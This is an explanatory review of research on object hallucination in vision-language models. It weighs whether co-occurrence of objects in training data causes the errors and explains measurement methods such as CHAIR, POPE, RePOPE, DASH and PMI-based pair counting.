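# Tracing Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models to Co-occurrence in Their Training Data

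## What the claim says and what would prove it

Object hallucination occurs when a vision-language model (VLM), a system that takes an image and text and produces text, names an object that is not in the image or confirms, when asked, that the object is there. For example, a VLM might describe a photograph of a dining table with no chairs as "a wooden dining table surrounded by chairs." One simple explanation is that the training data contained many dining tables with chairs, so the model added chairs to its description. Researchers usually put this explanation in terms of co-occurrence, the appearance of two objects in the same training image, caption or instruction example.

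Published cases look similar. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) reports a description in which LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open VLM, adds a dining table, a chair and a book that are not in the picture. The paper treats them as co-occurring objects, based on a word cloud of the model's own outputs. In *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 captions an eating scene and mentions a "long dining table" that is not visible. That paper attributes the error to knowledge the VLM inherited from its language model. These may be competing explanations or the same explanation in different terms. Deciding which requires knowing how a VLM comes to associate tables with chairs.

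### Parts and training of a VLM

Most current VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into a list of vectors, a connector that converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts, and the language model, which writes the answer. *Molmo2* (2026), the report on a VLM with open weights and data, calls this the common design. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026) describe a typical version in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*. They resize the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. The encoder cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. The connector, a small two-layer network, merges the vectors from each 2-by-2 block of patches into one vector, the size the language model uses for words. An image of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 1,024 patches and then 256 "visual tokens", which enter the language model together with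 the user's text.

The language model then writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With v for the visual tokens, x for the prompt and y for the output, the probability of a whole answer is

P(y₀, …, yₙ | v, x) = P(y₀ | v, x) × P(y₁ | v, x, y₀) × … × P(yₙ | v, x, y₀, …, yₙ₋₁).

Once the model has written "a wooden dining table surrounded by", the probability of "chairs" depends on both the visual tokens and the words "dining table". A language model given the same text but no image would also assign "chairs" a high probability.

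The parts learn from different data. The language model starts on text alone. The vision encoder often starts on image-caption pairs, as in CLIP, a widely used encoder that learned to match pictures with their captions. Developers then usually freeze both and train the connector on more image-caption pairs. Caption data here means the pairs used to train either the encoder or the connector. Next, developers train the model on instruction data, which is questions and requests about images with their answers, often updating all three parts. Some add a final round of reinforcement learning.

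These distinctions are less clear in large recent models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens of caption pairs, visual knowledge and text recognition data, then training the whole model on about a trillion tokens that mixed image data with plain text. Shapourian and colleagues describe a newer approach, native multimodal pretraining, which introduces images early, while the language model is still learning from text. With such a model, it is harder to tell which kind of data supplied an association.

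Other models also wrote much of the data. A specially tuned VLM rewrote the web captions for Qwen3-VL to make them fuller. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that GPT-4 wrote instruction data for LLaVA from lists of recognised objects, without interpreting the images itself. A caption or answer can therefore mention a chair with a table when the image shows no chair beside the table, so a count of pairs means little unless we know whether researchers counted them in captions, answers or images. Sometimes nobody outside a company can count them. Shapourian and colleagues note that many competitive open models rely heavily on synthetic data from closed ones.

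### From captioning systems to VLMs

The idea predates today's vision-language models. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied captioning systems, which were much smaller networks trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human captions and labels for 80 kinds of object. They suspected that these systems hallucinated objects mainly because they misread the image or because they relied on a language prior, meaning what they had learned about which words "go together" regardless of what the picture shows.

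To tell these apart, they trained two more models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted each word from the preceding words alone. They then checked which model's predictions the captioner's errors resembled. One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image had no fork. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model predicted fork, spoon and bowl. Captioners that hallucinated more tended to make errors like the language model's. In nearly every system, the most frequently hallucinated object was the dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "top". Captions also mentioned surfboards on beaches that had none.

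They also used a split of COCO in which the object pairs in the test captions never occur in the training captions. On this split, 11.3% of one leading system's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 8.4% on the usual split. This is consistent with the system relying on familiar pairs, although the two splits differ in their test images as well as their training data.

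Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, shifted the explanation from words to images. Given a photograph of a man on a beach, one standard captioner wrongly mentioned a surfboard and another a frisbee. Biten and colleagues called the co-occurrence of object categories in training images the "main cause" of such errors. They stated this as a premise, before the experiment in which they trained captioners on altered captions.

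In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to VLMs, proposing that they hallucinate objects that often appear with the visible ones in instruction data. The researchers counted how often objects appear together in COCO, because developers had built most of the instruction data from it.

The meaning of "language prior" has changed since 2018. The language model of 2018 was trained only on COCO captions, so its priors were co-occurrence patterns in caption data. The language model inside a VLM is trained on vast amounts of text before it is given any images. *NoLan* (2026) compares LLaVA's output with what its language model predicts from text input alone, and attributes hallucinations to language priors. A pairing that appears in such a comparison may come from text that never accompanied an image.

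### Three claims that papers merge

*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the modern version of the claim, proposing that object hallucination "primarily stems from spurious correlations" that arise when models strongly associate co-occurring objects during training, so that the visual context leads the model to name an absent object. This proposal makes claims about which objects the model names, what in the image makes it name them, and where it learned to do so.

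The *typicality claim* is that the absent objects a model names are typical of the scene, such as chairs rather than bicycles beside a table. It describes a pattern in the errors but not the cause. A high base rate, meaning that an object appears often in the data regardless of what appears with it, can produce this pattern without any learned link between objects. *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025), which studies models that read three-dimensional scans of rooms, ranks objects by how often the models hallucinate them. It finds that the probability of an object appearing, given that some other object is present, falls in roughly the same order, and suggests that a model might learn a dependency between tables and chairs. But the ranked objects include floor, wall and door. Nearly every room has a floor, so a model that reported a floor in every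 scan, whatever else the scan contained, could produce a similar curve.

Visual resemblance can also produce errors that look like effects of co-occurrence. In *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025), a model given a picture of bananas also names apples, which often appear with bananas. The paper traces most hallucinations to image regions that the model misreads as the absent object. In one analysis, it attributes 80% of the changes in hallucinated objects to this visual bias and 8.6% to language priors.

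The *scene claim* is that the visible scene causes the model to name the object. For the dining-table photograph, this means that the same model would mention chairs less often if someone removed the table from the picture and changed nothing else.

The *training-data claim* is that the model names the chairs because of how often tables and chairs appeared together in a particular training set. This is a counterfactual about a different model. Let D be the original training data and D′ a copy in which tables and chairs appear together less often, while the number of tables, the number of chairs and everything else stay the same. Train one model on each by the same procedure, and show both the same photographs of tables without chairs. If h is the share of those photographs for which a model names chairs, the claim is that

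E[h(model trained on D)] − E[h(model trained on D′)] > 0.

E is the average over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, because two runs on identical data also differ. Keeping "everything else" the same is an ideal, because chairs moved away from tables will co-occur with something new elsewhere in the data.

The size of the difference matters as well as its sign. Suppose the model trained on D names chairs in 30% of the photographs and the model trained on D′ in 28%. The pairing would then be a cause, but not the primary one.

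The claim also has to specify the data and the pairs. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls spurious correlations in training data an important driver of VLM failures, referring to correlations between objects and their backgrounds, such as the characteristic settings of objects in COCO. Someone could remove those correlations without changing how often objects appear together, such as tables with chairs.

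The scene claim can be true of a model even if the training-data claim is false. Suppose the model's language model learned from novels and furniture catalogues that tables have chairs. Removing the table from the photograph would remove the chairs from the caption, but breaking up the table-and-chair pairs in the caption data might not.

The analysis itself can contain merged claims. *ReactBench* (2026) deletes an object from an image and examines cases where the VLM still reports it. A language model then sorts these errors by cause. One of the sorting prompts already describes any visual evidence the VLM offers as "confabulation driven by co-occurrence priors", so the language model only chooses which type of prior was at work. It has no option for other causes, such as a misread shadow or a trace left by the editing.

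### The world as a common cause

An obvious test of the training-data claim is to count how often pairs of objects appear together in the data and check whether the frequent pairs match the model's hallucinations. A match wouldn't prove the claim by itself, because objects such as tables and chairs also appear together in the world, and that pattern shapes everything else in the problem as well as the training data.

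The causes of a model's answer can be drawn as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Co-occurrence of objects in the world has an arrow to the caption data, because people photograph furnished rooms and write down what they see. It also has arrows to the text corpora, because people write about pulling up a chair to the table, and to the test images. The caption data, the text corpora and the instruction data each have an arrow to the trained model. Developers largely make the instruction data from the same kinds of picture as the caption data. The model and the test image both have arrows to the answer.

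When the training-data claim is about captions, it is that the caption data affects the answers through what the model learns from it. Co-occurrence in the world is a confounder because it affects both the captions and the errors. It raises the number of table-and-chair pairs in the captions, but it also raises the number of hallucinated chairs in ways that bypass the captions, through the language model's training text or the test photographs. For instance, a photograph of a table may well contain a half-hidden chair that the annotators left out, so that a correct answer counts as a hallucination. The pair count could therefore predict the errors even if the model had learned nothing about furniture from captions.

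There is direct evidence that pictures and text share this structure. In *You shall know an object by the company it keeps*, Sadeghi, McClelland and Hoffman (2015) took 15,875 photographs in which one person had labelled the objects, and computed how similar the surroundings of any two objects were. They did the same for words in the British National Corpus, about 87 million words of English. For the 122 objects they could compare, the two sets of similarities were significantly associated.

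The match is only partial. Bonner and Epstein (2021), in *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics of vision*, point out that fruit and kitchen items are associated in photographs in a way that text does not capture well. Neither study concerns VLMs, and both measure shared surroundings rather than raw pair counts. The mismatches are still useful, since a pair that is common in photographs but rare in text could help experimenters tell the two sources apart. The overlap is often closer in VLM research. For example, Li and colleagues tested their models on COCO photographs after developers had built most of the instruction data from COCO.

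Other papers use "confounder" to mean something else because they draw a different graph. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (Yang, Zhang and Cai, 2020) puts the dataset at the top, with arrows to the image features and to the caption, because training shapes both. In its example, "person" accompanies 54% of the occurrences of "remote" in the training captions, far more than "bed" does, and this biases the captioner towards "person". Xu and colleagues draw a similar graph with a variable for co-occurrence bias. In both graphs, the confounded relation is between image and answer. In the training-data claim, the data is the suspected cause, so the confounder is something that influences the data. Xu and colleagues also define their variable as a statistical pattern in the training data that reflects the model's tendency to associate objects. This combines the pattern and the tendency in one variable,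 so the graph omits the link between them, which is what needs proof.

A better template comes from work on text-only models. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, asked whether a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" simply picks the place that most often appears near Obama's name. In their graph, facts about the world shape both the corpus and the test questions, so corpus counts alone show only a correlation. They adjusted for the confounders with a standard formula:

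P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over all values z.

Here do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of observing it, and Z stands for the confounders. The method in effect compares cases with the same value of Z, then averages across the values of Z. They found significant effects of co-occurrence across 32 language models. The method works only if the graph is right and Z includes every confounder that matters. For tables and chairs, that would require a measure of how often they appear together in the world, separate from the photographs and texts that train the models, and such a measure is hard to obtain.

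### Which evidence bears on which claim

| Evidence | What the researcher does | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Counts pairs in a dataset and compares the counts with the errors | Typicality | Base rates, text corpora, the world as common cause |
| Image edit | Makes a counterfactual image, with one object removed or replaced and the rest unchanged, and asks again | Scene | Where the model acquired the association |
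| Training-data attribution | Estimates how much each training example contributed to an output | Training data, as an estimate | Whether the estimate is accurate, and whether the pairing is what made the examples matter |
| Data ablation | Removes or alters chosen training data, retrains and compares the models | Training data | What else the alteration changed, and whether other models would respond alike |

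Correlation can still count against the training-data claim if, after adjusting for base rates, frequent pairs are no more likely than rare ones to produce errors. Xu and colleagues intervened on images, making 1,387 edited pictures from 757 originals, but changed no model's training data. Their causal language therefore applies to the scene claim, not the training-data claim.

Attribution methods link a model's outputs more directly to its training data. The best known, the influence function, uses gradients to approximate how an output would change if one training example had more or less weight. Elazar and colleagues object that this doesn't explain a model's behaviour in abstract terms. Their objection applies here because how often two objects appear together is a pattern across thousands of examples.

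They describe retraining on data with altered co-occurrence as the classic way to show causation, but highly impractical for large language models. It is also impractical for large VLMs, since three of Qwen3-VL's four pretraining stages update every parameter, on about 2.1 trillion tokens in all. An experimenter can instead alter a smaller set of captions or instructions and retrain from that stage. This tests only whether the pairing in that stage changes the errors, given what the language model and the vision encoder had already learned about tables and chairs.

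## Measuring which absent objects a model names

Correlation, image edits, attribution and data ablation all start from a record of the absent objects that a model names. Researchers get that record either by checking the objects in the model's description of an image or by asking the model whether a particular object is there. The standard procedure for checking descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in their study of captioning systems. For questions, researchers typically use POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from Li and colleagues. Both procedures usually use COCO photographs and their object labels.

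### Checking captions with CHAIR

To compute CHAIR, a program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to map words to COCO classes, so that "player" becomes "person". A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then compares the resulting classes with the objects known to be in the image.

Those known objects come from COCO's labels and from captions that people wrote for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, so with labels alone, a model that correctly called a coffee table a "table" could be marked wrong. Captions alone would miss many visible objects because people often don't mention them.

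The procedure gives two rates:

CHAIRᵢ = wrong objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one wrong object / all captions

For example, one system captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The program finds a person, a cell phone and a bench in the caption. One of these three objects is absent from the photograph, so the object-level rate is 1/3 and the caption-level rate is 1. If a second caption named two objects, both present, the rates for the pair of captions would be 1/5 and 1/2.

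The matching is crude. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *THRONE* that the synonym list treats "seat" as a chair, so "toilet seat" counts as a mention of a chair. This is worse than random noise when tracing pairs of objects, because it adds false mentions of chairs specifically to pictures of toilets. An analyst could mistake that pattern for a learned link between toilets and chairs.

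CHAIR also does not measure what a caption leaves out. Kaul and colleagues note that a model would get a perfect score if it named one object correctly in one image and wrote "a natural scene" for every other image. A retrained model can therefore improve its CHAIR score just by naming fewer objects.

### How prompts and caption length change the rate

In 2023, Li and colleagues gave five VLMs two similar prompts. When they asked LLaVA to "generate a short caption of the image", 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object. When they asked for "a brief description of the given image", the rate was 62.7%, and the captions were about 40% longer. For mPLUG-Owl, another open VLM, the rate rose from 25.4% to 76.8% as the captions nearly tripled in length. InstructBLIP wrote very short captions under both prompts and stayed below 4%.

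Captions that mention more objects are more likely to contain an error, partly because each mention is another chance to be wrong. If each mention is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a caption with n mentions contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, that is 27% for three mentions and 47% for six, even though the error rate per mention is the same.

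But LLaVA's object-level rate also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%, so the extra mentions were less accurate than the earlier ones. This fits with where hallucinations occurred in the short captions of 2018. Those captions averaged nine words, and the hallucinated object was on average the sixth, so the system was already continuing from its own earlier words.

The earlier words in a caption may themselves be wrong. Rohrbach and colleagues compared a system's ordinary captions with the ones it produced when they blocked it from naming absent objects. The text after the hallucinated word differed 47.3% of the time. In one case, a hallucinated cat led to a hallucinated chair. An analyst who considered only the objects visible in the photograph would pair the chair with the wrong object.

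### Asking about absent objects with POPE

Li and colleagues took 500 images from COCO's validation set, each with more than three labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each image in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three questions are about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three versions of the test, called splits, which differ only in how the absent objects are chosen:

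- **Random:** any three objects that the image lacks.
- **Popular:** the three most frequent objects in the dataset that the image lacks.
- **Co-occurrence** (the paper calls it "adversarial"): the three absent objects that most often appear in images with the objects that are present.

For example, a photograph might show a dining table with a cup and a bowl but no chair. The three questions whose correct answer is "yes" are about the table, the cup and the bowl. The three whose correct answer is "no" might be about a kite, a zebra and a toothbrush in the random split; a person, a car and a chair in the popular split; and a chair, a person and a fork in the co-occurrence split. If a model answers yes for the table, the cup, the bowl and the chair on the co-occurrence split, and no for the rest, it gets five of six answers right. Its precision (the share of its yes answers that are correct)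 is 3/4, and its recall (the share of present objects for which it answers yes) is 3/3. POPE's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.86.

The false-positive rate is the share of absent objects that the model reports as present, here 1/3. It is more useful for tracing hallucinations than F1, which combines these errors with failures to detect objects that are present.

The chair is on both the popular and the co-occurrence lists in this example. Such overlap is hard to avoid because the co-occurrence split ranks objects by raw counts, so common objects tend to rank high whatever the image shows. A model that answered yes to common objects would therefore do worse on this split than on the random one. Comparing the co-occurrence split with the popular split is fairer, though the overlap makes that comparison harder to interpret too.

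A tendency to say yes can also hide any effect of co-occurrence. In 2023, LLaVA answered yes to 95% of the questions on the random split and 99% on the co-occurrence split, although yes was correct for only half of them. Error rates could therefore hardly differ from one absent object to another. InstructBLIP's answers were more balanced, and its published scores imply false-positive rates of about 16% on the random split, 31% on the popular split and 45% on the co-occurrence split.

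Li and colleagues argue that POPE scores depend less on prompt wording than CHAIR scores do. Across four wordings, LLaVA's POPE F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 for its object-level CHAIR rate. This comparison is weak evidence, because a model that always says yes gets an F1 of 66.7 under any wording, and LLaVA's four F1 scores ranged from 66.7 to 68.7.

Wording mattered much more in a later test. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) collected images that had led a VLM to answer that an absent object was present, then repeated the question in 11 wordings. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA, still answered yes about 80% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. PaliGemma, a small open VLM from Google, averaged 72%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. It answered yes only 31% of the time to "Is OBJ in the image?" (OBJ stands for the object's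 name), and its developers had trained it on questions in nearly that form. Training on one wording can evidently suppress an error that returns under another.

### Captions and questions can disagree

Kaul and colleagues show that the two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same picture. LLaVA-1.5 described a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a moving car, without mentioning a traffic light. When asked whether there was one, it answered yes and placed the man near it. Another image showed bananas in a fruit shop. The model correctly answered that there were no apples or oranges, but its free description put apples on the left and oranges in the middle.

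They also ranked 11 VLMs by errors in free descriptions and by POPE score, and the rank correlation was only 0.2. However, the two scores differ in more than answer format, since the description score also gives more weight to precision and averages over object classes.

Li and colleagues had found much closer agreement by comparing individual objects. InstructBLIP answered "no" when asked about 1,303 objects, and its captions mentioned none of them. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and its captions mentioned five of them. But short captions leave out most absent objects anyway, so a model can pass this check without being very consistent. A stricter check would ask the model about each object it hallucinated in long captions.

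Captions and yes/no questions measure different probabilities. A caption shows whether the model mentions a chair without being asked about one, whereas a question puts "chair" into the prompt and measures the probability of "yes". Questions suit a comparison of many pairs, because the model is asked about every object. Captions are closer to the complaint that started this research, but an object may be absent from a caption only because the model stopped writing. Changing the training captions could reduce one kind of error without reducing the other.

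POPE also covers few object pairs. Its three splits together include at most nine absent objects per image, and two of the splits favour frequent ones. Kaul and colleagues instead asked about all 80 classes in each of 5,000 images. LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7%, and they concluded that POPE greatly underestimates hallucination. Part of this fall is expected because asking about more absent objects creates more chances for a false yes, while the number of present objects stays small. A better reason for asking about every class is that it covers the rare pairs, which any test of co-occurrence needs for comparison.

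### Label errors that look like hallucinations

COCO's annotators missed half-hidden objects such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in a coleslaw. POPE's co-occurrence split selects the objects most likely to be present but unlabeled, so missing labels would raise the error rate on that split even for a model that never hallucinated.

In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the questions for all 500 images. Of the questions whose official answer was "no", 0.3% in the random split, 2.6% in the popular split and 2.2% in the co-occurrence split were about an object that was in the image. Another 1.3%, 4.4% and 7.3% were ambiguous, for instance because COCO's annotators had not agreed on whether a teddy bear is a bear.

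These shares are small, but recent models also make few errors. Each split has 1,500 questions about absent objects, so about 140 labels were doubtful in the co-occurrence split and 24 in the random split. InternVL2.5-78B, a large open VLM, had 112 false positives in the co-occurrence split and 12 in the random split. The doubtful labels could in principle have produced the whole difference between the two splits.

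Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored the models again. The table shows how many false positives InternVL2.5-78B and two smaller open VLMs had before and after these changes.

| Model | Random | Popular | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-4B | 24 → 49 | 88 → 80 | 146 → 123 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 → 33 | 68 → 62 | 112 → 85 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 10 → 29 | 46 → 47 | 64 → 57 |

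The increase on the random split comes mainly from the half of the test where the official answer is "yes". About 140 of those answers were also wrong, because annotators had, for example, labelled a scooter as a motorcycle or parsley as broccoli. After correction, these became questions about absent objects. The same questions appear in every split, so they add the same number of false positives to each and don't change the differences between splits.

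The gap between the co-occurrence and random splits shrank from 122 to 74 errors for Ovis2-4B, from 100 to 52 for InternVL2.5-78B and from 54 to 28 for PaliGemma2-3B. Bad or ambiguous labels therefore accounted for roughly 40% to 50% of the original gap.

The gap between the co-occurrence and popular splits, which is more informative about pairing, is smaller. After correction, it was 43, 23 and 10 errors. PaliGemma2-3B's corrected false-positive rates on the two splits were 3.8% and 3.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

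### Saturation and harder tests

Recent models make too few errors on POPE for detailed tracing. PaliGemma answered yes to only 137 of the 4,500 questions about objects labeled absent. When Augustin and colleagues checked those images, 35 contained the object and 31 were ambiguous. That leaves 71 clear errors for studying dozens of objects and hundreds of object pairs.

The researchers built a harder test by searching ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might lead a VLM to report the object when it was absent. The researchers retrieved images matching each description and kept those in which the VLM reported the object but a separate object detector found almost no sign of it. They then retrieved similar images to see whether the error recurred.

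A second version of the search starts from a generated image instead of a description. The researchers adjusted the inputs C of an image generator to minimise

−log p(VLM says "yes" | image(C)) − log(1 − p(detector finds the object | image(C))).

The first term rewards images that lead the VLM to report the object, and the second penalises images that actually contain it. The resulting image served as a query for finding similar real photographs.

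People checked images that had fooled two further VLMs and selected 1,341 of them for a benchmark called DASH-B. On average, three recent open models not used in the search correctly rejected the absent object in 96% of cases on POPE and 49% on DASH-B.

The researchers chose the images because they had fooled other models, so the 49% doesn't estimate how these models do on ordinary photographs. The first version of the search can't show that co-occurrence is the main cause of errors, because its instructions asked the language model for things that often appear with the object. The second version, which is more informative on this point, found that PaliGemma reported leopards in pictures of beads and sausages in pictures of baobab trees. The baobab error looks more like a result of visual resemblance than of co-occurrence.

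The search also found more errors for rare objects than for common ones. For example, PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of empty mountainsides. In POPE, by contrast, models make more errors on popular objects than on random ones, but all of POPE's objects come from COCO's 80 everyday classes. A model may over-report common objects because they appear often in its training data, and rare ones because it never learned to distinguish them from their surroundings. A test limited to COCO would miss the errors on rare objects.

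### Mentions that are not claims

Captions can also mention an object without claiming that it is present, a problem that yes/no questions avoid. A caption that describes "a bench for people to sit on" does not say that anyone is there, but CHAIR matches the word "people" and checks whether the image contains a person. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) calls such mentions non-assertive and divides them into four kinds: purposes (as with the bench), depictions ("a painting of a ship"), negations ("no cars are visible") and hedges ("possibly a remote control").

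NAME-Bench contains 25,497 object mentions from five VLMs' captions of COCO images. GPT-4o labelled each mention, using only the caption, as asserting or not asserting that the object was present. Its labels matched those of two human annotators about 91% of the time on a sample of 250. CHAIR counted about half of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. The method from *THRONE*, which uses language models to read the caption, also counted about half, although it handled negations well.

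Such mentions make up about 2% of the hallucinations that CHAIR counts for LLaVA-1.5, so they hardly matter there, but they make up 28% to 37% for the four newer models. Of the objects the newer models describe as present, 6% to 9% are hallucinated, compared with 28% for LLaVA-1.5, and the newer models use non-assertive language three to four times as often. Kaul and colleagues compared CHAIR with human judgements and estimated that 91% of the hallucinations it flagged were real, but they studied an older generation of models, so their estimate is less reassuring for newer ones.

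Purpose mentions are especially misleading for tracing because they often name an object that usually appears with the one being described. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, 48% of the purpose mentions were of people and 26% were of sports balls. Counting a phrase like "a bench for people to sit on" as an error would make it look as though benches lead the model to hallucinate people, when the phrase only describes what a bench is for. Retraining the model without captions that pair benches with people might also make such phrases less frequent, which would improve its CHAIR score even if it hallucinated as much as before.

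Hedges are harder to classify, since "possibly a bird" is arguably a weak claim that a bird is there. Hsu and colleagues do not count hedges as assertions, but they also tested counting them. Researchers comparing models need to choose one convention in advance and apply it to every model.

### A checklist for a usable measure

- **Score specific pairs.** For tables and chairs, measure how often the model names a chair in photographs that contain a table but no chair, and how often it does so in photographs with neither.
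- **Choose the absent objects before running the model.** Include rare companions as well as frequent ones, and objects that are equally common in the data but rarely appear with what is visible.
- **Check the images by eye.** Two people should look at every image in which any of the compared models reports the object. Drop the ambiguous cases for all models alike and publish how many there were.
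- **Collect captions and yes/no answers, and report them separately.** Use several wordings of each prompt.
- **Control for length.** Set the same maximum for every model, report the number of objects mentioned per caption, and prefer the object-level rate to the caption-level rate.
- **Report the false-positive rate beside the share of present objects the model finds.** Otherwise a model can look better by naming less or by saying no more often.
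- **Count only claims.** Read each flagged mention in its sentence, and settle how to treat hedges before seeing the results.
- **Keep ordinary photographs apart from images selected to fool a model.** The first give an error rate, and the second give enough errors to study.

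## Counting co-occurrence and testing whether it predicts the errors

To test whether co-occurrence predicts hallucinations, a researcher needs two numbers for each pair of objects: how often the VLM names the second object in images that contain the first but not the second, and how strongly the two are associated in some dataset. The strength of association depends on the formula and on what the researcher counts, and changing either can reverse a ranking of pairs.

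### Raw frequency and PMI

In an invented dataset of 100,000 captions, a table appears in 10,000, a chair in 12,000, and both in 6,000. A person appears in 50,000 captions, and 6,500 of those also mention a table.

The simplest measure is conditional frequency, the share of table captions that also mention the other object. It is 0.65 for a person and 0.60 for a chair, but it doesn't account for how common each object is across all captions. Half of all captions mention a person, so 5,000 table captions would mention one by chance, compared with 1,200 for a chair. The real counts are 1.3 times the chance level for people and 5 times for chairs, so chairs are more strongly associated with tables.

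PMI is the logarithm of that ratio:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The pointwise mutual information of table and chair is log₂ [0.06 / (0.1 × 0.12)] = log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. For table and person it is log₂ [0.065 / (0.1 × 0.5)] = log₂ 1.3, or 0.38 bits. Chair therefore ranks above person by this measure, even though person appears with table more often.

Conditional frequency may better predict which absent objects a model names most often in photographs of tables, because a model that names people everywhere will name them there too. But PMI matches the training-data claim more closely, because it removes the part of the count that base rates alone would produce.

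PMI can be high for rare objects even when there is little evidence of an association. Suppose only 10 captions mention a napkin ring, and all 10 also mention a table. The napkin ring's PMI with table is 3.32 bits, higher than the chair's, and it would be the same if there were only one such caption. One remedy is to ignore pairs below a minimum count. Another is to use normalised PMI, which divides PMI by −log₂ P(a, b), which is large for rare pairs.

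| Measure | Chair with table | Person with table | Napkin ring with table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with both | 6,000 | 6,500 | 10 |
| Share of table captions | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.001 |
| That share minus the share of other captions | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| PMI (bits) | 2.32 | 0.38 | 3.32 |
| Normalised PMI | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The measure in the third row is less common in this literature but easy to interpret. It corresponds directly to a test of how much more often the model names a chair in photographs with a table than in photographs without one.

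### What to count

The invented dataset consists of captions, but researchers have also counted pairs in image labels, in instruction data and in the models' own output.

Image labels are the cleanest source of co-occurrence counts, because annotators looked for every object on a fixed list. They also differ the most from the text a VLM learns to write. Suppose a training photograph shows a cake on a table with four chairs around it, and the caption is "a birthday cake on a table". The labels add one to the count for the pair table and chair, but the caption trains the model to describe the photograph without mentioning the chairs.

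Counting words in captions avoids that problem, but a few long texts can dominate the totals. *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.6 object words per caption. A caption with four object words contains six pairs, while a machine-written description with 15 contains 105. The same paper extends the idea to relationships and finds that VLMs wrongly report common ones, such as riding a bike. This complicates counting objects, because a model that wrongly describes a parked bicycle as being ridden will probably add a rider too.

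In instruction data, an example can mention two objects together while teaching the model that one of them is absent. Hu, Tu and Sang (2024), in *Prescribing the Right Remedy*, describe LRV-Instruction, a dataset that includes misleading questions about absent objects so that models learn to answer no. A program that counts words would record "Is there a chair at the table?" followed by "No" as another example of a chair and a table appearing together.

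Counting object pairs in a model's output measures what the model tends to mention together. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* builds a network of objects from the model's own responses, linking two objects more strongly the more responses mention both. This suits the paper's aim, which is to imitate the model's errors for use in further training. But these counts can't serve as evidence about the training data, because each time the model hallucinates a chair beside a table, the error strengthens the link that is supposed to explain it.

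### The ten commonest companions of a dining table

Li and colleagues used COCO's image labels as a substitute for the instruction data. They had four VLMs describe COCO validation images and ranked the other object classes by how often they appear with a dining table. In the images with tables, the models hallucinated objects from the top-ranked classes most often, and hallucinations became less frequent further down the ranking.

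To put a figure on this, they defined a hit ratio:

HR_C@k(o) = (1/m) × Σᵢ [Hit@k(i, o) / Hallucinated(i)]

Here o is an object in the picture, such as a dining table, and m is the number of images that contain it. Hallucinated(i) is the number of absent objects that the model named for image i, and Hit@k(i, o) is how many of those are among the k objects that most often appear with o. For example, a model might name an absent chair, fork and bicycle in one image of a dining table and an absent person in another. If all but the bicycle are among the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables, the ratios are 2/3 and 1, and their average is 0.83. The ratio is undefined for an image without hallucinations, so the average presumably leaves such images out.

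A second ratio, HR_A@k, applies the same calculation to all n images and the k most common objects overall. The table gives both ratios for k = 10. It also gives the share calculated by pooling all the hallucinated objects in images that contain a table, instead of averaging image by image.

| Model | Commonest objects, all images | Commonest companions, table images | Commonest companions, pooled |
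|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 55% | 66% | 72% |
| LLaVA | 46% | 56% | 61% |
| Multimodal-GPT | 42% | 57% | 54% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 46% | 56% | 64% |

If every class were equally likely to be hallucinated, ten of COCO's 80 classes would make up 12.5% of the errors, so all these figures are high. Li and colleagues conclude that VLMs tend to hallucinate objects that are common in the instruction data or that often appear with the objects in the image.

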